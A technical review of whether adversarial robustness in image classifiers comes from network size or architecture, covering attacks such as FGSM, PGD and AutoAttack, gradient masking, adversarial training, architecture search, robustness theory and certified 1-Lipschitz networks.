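# Does adversarial robustness come from a network's size or from its architecture?

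## The question, and how robustness and size are measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a well-known network gave a photograph a different label after they added a pattern too faint to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Some networks resist adversarial examples much better than others, and researchers still disagree about why.

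Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that larger networks withstood attacks better, and concluded that robust classification takes significantly more capacity than ordinary classification. Capacity is a network's size, which can be measured by its number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or by the amount of arithmetic needed to process one image. But Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) reported in *When NAS Meets Robustness* that a network of 5.5 million parameters, found by automated search, was more robust than a conventional one of 36 million.

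These findings are compatible because they bear on different claims. The capacity claim is that making a given design bigger makes it more robust. To test it, you enlarge the design and change nothing else. Guo and colleagues accept this claim themselves, writing that more parameters bring more robustness within one family of networks.

The topology claim is that one of two equally sized networks can be more robust because of which operations it uses and how they connect, apart from its width or depth. A clean test needs two networks of the same size, trained with the same recipe (schedule, weight decay, data, loss, stopping point). It also needs a definition of "the same size", which is harder to choose than it sounds. A small network that is more robust than a big one is suggestive evidence, since it shows that parameter count isn't the only factor, but it doesn't identify what caused the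 difference.

Another claim is that some architectures are inherently robust, meaning they resist attack without being trained to. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary search to look for such architectures. After ordinary training, the best network it found had an accuracy of 47.88% under a weak attack and 0.13% under a stronger one. Because the claim's plausibility depends on the attack, this report describes the attacks before the evidence.

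### Adversarial examples and two attacks

Take a classifier $g$ that gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. By the definition that Croce and Hein (2020) use in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

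The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a norm $p$. The $L_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, while the $L_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs (32×32 pixels) in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. The usual limit there is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 whole-number scale used in image files. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and limit.

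Such a small change can do so much damage because images have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$. If the attacker adds $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel is fixed, but the effect grows with $n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the output can move by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, which is why networks can tolerate noise and still fail against an attacker.

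Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image, for a network with weights $\theta$ and an image with true label $y$, and takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

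The sign of the gradient for each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the sign and changes every value by the maximum amount allowed.

One big step works well only if the loss is roughly linear across the whole permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

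$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside $S$ to the nearest point in $S$. For $L_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel value. The attack usually starts from a random point in $S$. The number in a label such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

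The choice of attack changes the score a lot. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Many reported differences between architectures are smaller than this ten-point spread for a single network. Comparing one network's FGSM score with another's PGD score is therefore useless, and comparing PGD-7 with PGD-20 is nearly as bad.

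### Gradient masking, and why AutoAttack exists

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient that helps them find adversarial examples. Without one, the attack fails, and the network gets a high robust accuracy even though adversarial examples exist within the limit. This is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

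They describe several ways it arises. A defence may contain operations without a proper derivative, or suffer from numerical instability, so that the gradient is missing or wrong. It may add randomness at test time, so that a single gradient is a poor estimate. Or the computation may be so deep that gradients vanish or explode on the way back to the input. Athalye and colleagues add that some defences break gradient descent unintentionally, because of how the network is designed. This matters when comparing architectures, because a new wiring pattern could raise a network's PGD score by making it harder to attack with gradients, without making it any harder to fool.

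Something is wrong with a robustness evaluation if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or if an attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can. It is also suspicious if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, if raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate, or if an attack with no limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. But the absence of these signs is only weak evidence that gradient masking is absent. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) constructs a counterexample that passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes from masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken.

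Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such mistakes rarer. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of them are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. APGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$. At set points, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check.

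The two versions differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which has a known weakness: when a network is extremely confident, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing, and rounding turns it into exactly zero. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The other version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio,

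$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} s_j \;-\; s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of class $j$, $y$ is the true class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling all scores leaves the ratio unchanged. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong classes in turn.) The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

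When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the DLR loss. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest attack. It is still the common test of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings and diversity of attacks.

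### Adversarial training

Standard training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, one runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, updates the weights using the perturbed images, and repeats with the next batch. With seven PGD steps, a common choice, each update takes eight forward and backward passes, where standard training takes one. This extra computation explains many shortcuts in the literature on architectures.

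Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples. On handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation limit is large, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the restricted set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD worked much better, and most of the strongest defences in Croce and Hein's evaluation were variations on it.

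The formula also helps to separate architecture from training. For a given data set and a fixed set $S$, the lowest value the expression can reach depends only on the architecture, as Mądry and colleagues point out. How close a network gets to that value also depends on the training recipe. Measured robust accuracy reflects both, so a design can score badly either because it can't represent a robust classifier or because the recipe didn't suit it, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

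### Architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of design. Given a set $A$ of candidate architectures, White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, state the aim as

$$\min_{a\in A} L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a), a\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*(a)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,a).$$

In principle, architecture search trains each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. A search for robustness instead compares candidates by their loss or accuracy under attack. Candidate sets range from a few thousand designs to more than $10^{20}$, so training every candidate is usually infeasible, and adversarial training requires even more computation for each one.

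The popular way to avoid this is to use a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a part. The searcher trains the supernet once, then switches off some of its connections to obtain each candidate, which inherits the remaining weights. This saves computation, but it assumes that candidates rank in the same order with inherited weights as they would after separate training. Guo and colleagues rely on a nearly monotonic relation between performance under the two conditions. However, *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) reports only a partial correlation in its own supernet, and an earlier survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), warns that there may be little correlation. A high score inside a supernet is therefore little more than a reason to train that design separately and test it.

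### Parameters and FLOPs

"Size" can mean a network's number of parameters or the amount of computation it performs, and in the networks used for images, one is a poor guide to the other. Guo and colleagues, for instance, call a fixed number of parameters a "computational budget", although networks with the same number of parameters can require different amounts of computation.

The basic operation in these networks is the convolution, which slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A layer with $k\times k$ filters, $C_{in}$ input channels and $C_{out}$ output channels has

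$$k^2\, C_{in}\, C_{out}$$

weights, leaving aside a small bias term. It uses every one of those weights at each of the $H\times W$ positions of its output, so it performs

$$H\, W\, k^2\, C_{in}\, C_{out}$$

multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). In a fully connected layer each weight does its work once per image, and the two counts are practically equal. In a convolution, as *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) notes, the amount of computation depends strongly on the size of the input, and the number of weights doesn't depend on it at all.

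Two layers with 3×3 filters show how far this goes:

| Channels in and out | Output size | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32×32 | 36,864 | 37.7 million |
| 256 | 8×8 | 589,824 | 37.7 million |

The two layers take the same amount of computation to run, but one has sixteen times as many weights as the other. This is typical, because image networks commonly halve the height and width of the image and double the channels as they go, which keeps the computation per layer the same and multiplies the weights by four each time. Most of the parameters therefore end up in the late layers. Trimming channels there can cut the parameter count sharply while saving much less computation, and adding layers near the input can add a lot of computation with hardly any parameters.

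The usual ways of enlarging a network also affect the two counts differently. Doubling the channels throughout roughly quadruples both weights and multiply-adds, and doubling the number of layers roughly doubles both. Doubling the height and width of the input quadruples the multiply-adds in the convolutions without changing their number of weights. A network can therefore be smaller than another by one measure and larger by the other. A claim that one topology is better at equal capacity is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was held equal.

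Papers usually report the number of operations in FLOPs (floating-point operations), but they don't agree on whether a multiply-add counts as one or two. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes the lack of consensus and counts one. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts two, as hardware makers do, and observes that computer-vision papers count one. Papers still differ on this, and *A reconfigurable smart camera implementation for jet flames characterization* (2026) includes the factor of 2 in its formula for convolutions. Either layer in the table could therefore be reported as 38 million FLOPs or as 75 million. If one paper's network seems to need half the FLOPs of another's, the difference may come only from the counting convention.

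### How big a gain has to be

Robust accuracy is measured on a finite set of test images, so it has a sampling error. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p$ near 50% and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 0.7 points if their errors were independent, but it is somewhat smaller in practice because both networks face the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A gain of a point or less may therefore be due to chance. The gap of nearly six points that Guo and colleagues reported between their small network and the conventional large one is far too large to come from sampling error.

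Strong attacks are slow, so people often run them on fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses 1,024 images per model, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

Training also adds noise, because the same architecture scores differently when trained from different random starting points. Valentim and colleagues adversarially trained two architectures ten times each, and the AutoAttack scores varied by ±0.66 and ±0.86 points around their averages. Many comparisons of architectures use only one training run for each.

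Papers don't always use the same denominator for robust accuracy. Valentim and colleagues count only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Over the whole test set, their robust accuracy under FGSM would be 44.76% instead of 47.88%, only because the denominator is larger.

Searches can also overstate robustness, because they report the best of many candidates. If a search scored each of 1,000 equally robust candidates on 10,000 images, with independent errors, the winner's score would be about 1.6 points above its true accuracy through selection alone. Scoring the winner again on images not used in the search corrects for this, and Valentim and colleagues did so by keeping the CIFAR-10 test set out of their search.

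## What theory says about size, and architectures with guaranteed robustness

Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack, which makes it awkward to prove theorems about, so theorists mostly study the Lipschitz constant instead. This is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies $|f(x)-f(z)|\le L\,\|x-z\|$ for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is small, a small change to an image changes the output only slightly, whichever attack produced it. Some theorists have worked out how big a model must be for its Lipschitz constant to be small. Others have built networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design, which gives them a kind of robustness that is guaranteed to hold against future attacks.

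### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data closely. Take $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, where each input consists of $d$ numbers and each label lies between −1 and 1, and a model with $p$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. Then, with high probability over the draw of the data, every function $f$ that the model can represent satisfies

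$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\gamma \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the training error lies below the noise level and $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels at all takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about $nd$.

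This result assumes, among other things, that the parameters have limited size and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Without these two conditions, $p$ would not measure capacity, because a single parameter with unlimited digits could store the whole training set.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data:

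$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and $c=L=1$, the chance that the output differs from its average by 0.1 or more is below one in two million. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both behave this way, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

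Finally, the labels must contain noise that no pattern predicts, and the model must fit them better than the noise level, which means it has memorised part of the noise. Without noise, there could be no lower bound on size, because a small smooth model can capture a clean pattern.

In outline, the proof starts with one fixed function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, either the set of inputs where $f$ is near +1 or the set where it is near −1 has probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$, so $f$ must be steep to be near each value on a fair share of the inputs. The chance that $f$ fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions (again ignoring logarithms). So the chance that any of them fits is at most about $\exp(p-nd/L^2)$, which is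 negligible unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Parameter count is nearly the only property of the architecture that matters in this argument. A weight that a convolution reuses across the image counts once, so the law concerns parameters, not FLOPs. Depth appears in a version for networks of $D$ layers, where the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, but it has almost no effect if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is controlled. If most weights are zero, the number of nonzero weights replaces $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. The law also applies to a small network made by compressing a large one. It therefore supports the capacity claim and gives no reason to prefer one topology over another of the same size.

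Guo and colleagues compared two networks, with 5.5 and 36 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Leaving out the hidden factors, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{154/5.5}\approx 5.3$ for the small network and $\sqrt{154/36}\approx 2.1$ for the large one, and lowering it to 1 would take 154 million parameters. The individual values mean little without the constants, but their ratio of 2.6 doesn't depend on $d$. The bound allows the large network to be more robust than the small one, but it was less robust in the comparison.

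That isn't a contradiction, because the law sets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant but no upper bound. Adding a tall, narrow spike between the training points to a smooth model that fits the data leaves the fit unchanged and takes hardly any more parameters, but it can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke show that the lower bound is attainable in principle. A sum of $n$ smooth bumps, one centred on each training point, fits the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs $n(d+1)$ parameters. This shows only that some model of that size is smooth, not that a given convolutional network can represent such a function or that training would find it.

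There are other gaps between the theorem and the experiments. The law concerns training error and the steepest slope anywhere, while the experiments measure robust accuracy, which depends on behaviour near test images. Bubeck and Sellke prove the law for the $L_2$ norm, but most experiments use $L_\infty$. They treat squared error first, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a later extension by Das and colleagues to common classification losses. The law's conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that earlier work had found early stopping helpful in adversarial training.

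The theory depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. The Hoeffding bound holds for any bounded random variable, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry gives a faster decay whenever $L<\sqrt{d/c}$. For CIFAR-10 and $c=1$, that means $L$ below about 55, which is the range of interest. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary bounded data. Without the factor $d$, the bound for 50,000 images and 5.5 million parameters is about 0.1, which is too low to rule out anything of interest. The paper also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size, which is practically 1 when $d=3{,}072$.

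It is also unclear which $d$ to use. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and the law then predicts that a smooth fit needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is very roughly right, and much closer than the 60,000 parameters that one per example would give. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the exercise highly speculative, with good reason, since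 the choice of $d$ can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Bounds that take training into account

The law of robustness covers every function a model can represent, however it was trained. To study the functions that training produces, theorists usually assume lazy training, in which the network is so wide that it reaches a low training error while its weights hardly move from their random starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its weights, which makes it possible to analyse.

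Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, used this regime to study width, depth and initialisation (the scale of the random starting weights). They measure how much the output changes, on average, when a random perturbation within an $L_2$ ball hits the input. For fully connected networks with $L$ layers of width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, and with He initialisation, a common scheme, this average change per unit of perturbation is at most of order

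$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}} .$$

The first term grows with width until $m=L^3/2$, then shrinks towards zero. So extra width hurts in narrow networks, helps in wide ones, and eventually makes no difference. Extra depth makes the bound worse. But under LeCun initialisation, which starts with smaller weights, depth helps because the bound has an additional factor of $(1/\sqrt2)^{L-2}$, which is 1/16 at ten layers. Earlier lazy-training bounds grew with the square root of the width, so part of the apparent disagreement about over-parameterised networks came from those bounds being looser.

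The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation has drawbacks. Each layer halves the signal's energy, as Zhu and colleagues note, which makes deep networks of this kind hard to train. As the outputs shrink, so do the gaps between class scores, so a smaller change may be enough to flip the label.

Their experiments on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10, agreed with the predicted directions. For networks whose weights move a lot, they could analyse only the early training of two-layer networks, where width helped throughout. These results all concern random perturbations, which ordinary networks tolerate fairly well. The results are upper bounds on an average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Practical networks may also be too narrow to reach the turning point. Taken literally, the formula for a 30-layer network puts that point at a width of 13,500, and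 image networks of that depth typically have hundreds of channels.

*Robust NAS under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers both adversarial training and the choice of architecture. Its search space consists of residual networks, in which a layer's input can skip past the layer. The choices are each layer's activation function, whether the layer has a skip connection and, in convolutional networks, the filter size. Training minimises the sum of the loss on clean images, weighted by $1-\beta$, and the loss on adversarial images, weighted by $\beta$.

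Their theorem uses the neural tangent kernel. For two images, this is the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights, taken at initialisation and in the limit of infinite width. If the kernel is large, a training step on one image also changes the output on the other a lot. For a two-class problem with $N$ training examples and labels $y$, the expected error under attack is at most of order

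$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,y^\top \tilde K^{-1}y}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The quantity $y^\top\tilde K^{-1}y$ is small if the kernel groups images in a way that matches their labels. Under pure adversarial training ($\beta=1$), $\tilde K$ is the kernel computed on images that have been through the attack twice, the second time starting from the result of the first.

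Unlike the law of robustness, this bound depends on topology, so two networks with equal parameter counts can have different kernels and therefore different guarantees. But a lower upper bound on error doesn't prove a lower error, so the theorem can't show that one architecture has lower error than another. It also assumes unit-length inputs, a single pass of gradient descent over the data, and a width above a threshold set by the proof. Wu and colleagues say that an analysis in the linear regime can't fully explain why networks succeed in practice. They offer the kernel as a score for screening candidates that takes little compute. On adversarially trained networks, a kernel computed from attacked images correlated better with measured accuracy than one computed from clean images.

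### Turning a Lipschitz constant into a guarantee

One can also skip the question of what training tends to produce and restrict the network so that it can't be steep. Let the network give scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$, let $x$ be a correctly classified image of class $c$, and define the margin as the gap between the top two scores,

$$M(x)=g_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}g_j(x).$$

If the network is 1-Lipschitz in $L_\infty$, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves each score by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker can at most lower the top score by $\epsilon$ and raise the runner-up by $\epsilon$, which shrinks the margin $M(x)$ by $2\epsilon$. If $M(x)>2\epsilon$, no permitted perturbation changes the label. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in $L_2$, the whole vector of scores moves by at most $\epsilon$. The margin shrinks most when the top score falls by $\epsilon/\sqrt2$ and the runner-up rises by the same amount,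 a total of $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, so the guaranteed radius is $M(x)/\sqrt2$. For a Lipschitz constant $L$, the guaranteed radius is $M(x)/(2L)$ in $L_\infty$ and $M(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$ in $L_2$.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least $\epsilon$. Computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network per image and no attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it. The true robust accuracy may be higher than the certified accuracy but not lower.

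Being 1-Lipschitz does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing any network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it still makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool, and its margins shrink by the same factor. A useful architecture can produce large margins under the constraint and has a bound on its Lipschitz constant that is accurate and quick to compute.

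A quick way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but for ordinary layers the result is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

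Orthogonal layers solve this because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves all $L_2$ distances. Each linear layer then has a constant of exactly 1 in every direction, and so does their product. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult. Many designs compute them from unconstrained weights through a formula such as the Cayley transform, $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, which is orthogonal whenever $A^\top=-A$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the orthogonal matrices directly with small rotations, approximating these by a few matrix multiplications and correcting the error once per pass through the data. The paper also proves that a convolution on a single channel (with wrap-around at the edges) preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. The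 LipNeXt network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels instead of using convolutions.

### L-infinity-distance networks

Orthogonal layers protect against $L_2$ perturbations. For $L_\infty$, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual neuron with

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b ,$$

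the largest difference between any input value and the corresponding weight, plus a constant. If no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the largest difference can't change by more than $\epsilon$ either. Each layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $L_\infty$, and so is any stack of them.

Training these networks is hard, because the gradient of a maximum depends on a single coordinate. When the researchers trained directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed during a pass through the data. They therefore started with a smoother norm ($p=8$) and gradually raised $p$ until it could be set to infinity. A six-layer network trained this way, on unmodified images only, reached 33.30% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and 56.80% accuracy on clean images. Replacing its last layer with a small conventional network raised certified accuracy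 to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy to 50.80%.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) then got 40.06% from the same architecture, a gain of nearly seven points, by changing only the training loss. During the smooth phase of training, the network isn't 1-Lipschitz. The paper's formula guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of about 600 for this network at $p=8$, so the original loss rewarded margins that didn't correspond to robustness. The new loss starts with cross-entropy and gradually shifts to a term that enlarges the margins of correctly classified images.

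They also proved that capacity of the right kind is enough for robustness on the training data, though the proof doesn't extend to new images. A two-layer network with one hidden unit per training image can store each image as that unit's weights and, for each class, output the negative distance to the nearest stored image. Differently labelled CIFAR-10 images lie far enough apart that this network would have 100% certified accuracy on the training set at 8/255. It would store about $nd$ numbers, or 154 million, which is the quantity in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

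A comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, only partly supports the topology claim. With perturbations limited to 1/255, Zhang, Cai and colleagues' combined network had 16.31% certified accuracy using 156 million FLOPs, while a conventional network had 15.86% using 5.22 billion. But under a PGD attack, the conventional network was more accurate, at 20.52% against 18.09%. The new neuron greatly reduced the computation needed to prove robustness, but this comparison doesn't show that it made the network harder to fool.

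### Certified accuracy and size

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks at several $L_2$ limits. Its closest competitor was BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Some of the networks below were also trained on images from a generative model. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
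|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
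| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These $L_2$ limits are much smaller than they look beside 8/255 in $L_\infty$. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes an $L_2$ change of about 443/255, and a guarantee at 36/255 in $L_2$ covers an $L_\infty$ attacker with a limit of only about 0.65/255. In tests, BRONet's robust accuracy fell from 68.8% under an $L_\infty$ attack at 2/255 to 21.0% at 8/255. Methods that train conventional networks for $L_\infty$ certificates guarantee about 35% accuracy at 8/255, with clean accuracy around 50%. So the 81.7% in the table isn't twice as good as the $L_\infty$-distance network's 40.06%, because the two figures are for different kinds of attack.

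Size clearly helps these networks, under some conditions. The cleanest test uses 400 classes of ImageNet and an $L_2$ limit of 1. Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a fixed depth of 32 layers, which raised its size from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters and its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width of 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, and going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6. When they varied the depth from 8 to 128 layers and adjusted the width to keep the total at 1 billion parameters, certified accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 30.0%. Within this design, the number of parameters mattered far more than how they were divided between depth and width.

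Larger networks also need more training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. With generated images, a further doubling of the parameters helped at all three perturbation limits. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) scaled BCOP, an older orthogonal design, from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters and gained about 6 points.

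Doubling LipNeXt from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on the full ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, by 0.9 points, from 40.3% to 41.2%. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, gained more from extra training data. Adding generated images raised its certified accuracy by 3.1 points, from 37.6% to 40.7%, with no change in architecture. Even 2 billion parameters is far fewer than Bubeck and Sellke guessed a robust ImageNet model would need, so these results can't refute their guess.

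The choice of orthogonal layer seems to matter less than the published records suggest. A network with Cayley layers and 21 million parameters was originally reported to have 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of size 36/255. A later version with 68 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 77.7%. When networks with seven different types of layer were all trained with generated images and had between 59 and 83 million parameters, their certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

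### The cost in clean accuracy

A network whose output can't change sharply with its input has trouble separating similar images of different classes by a wide margin, and widening the margins reduces the number of images it labels correctly. With adaptive orthogonal convolutions, one training configuration reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while another reached 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy.

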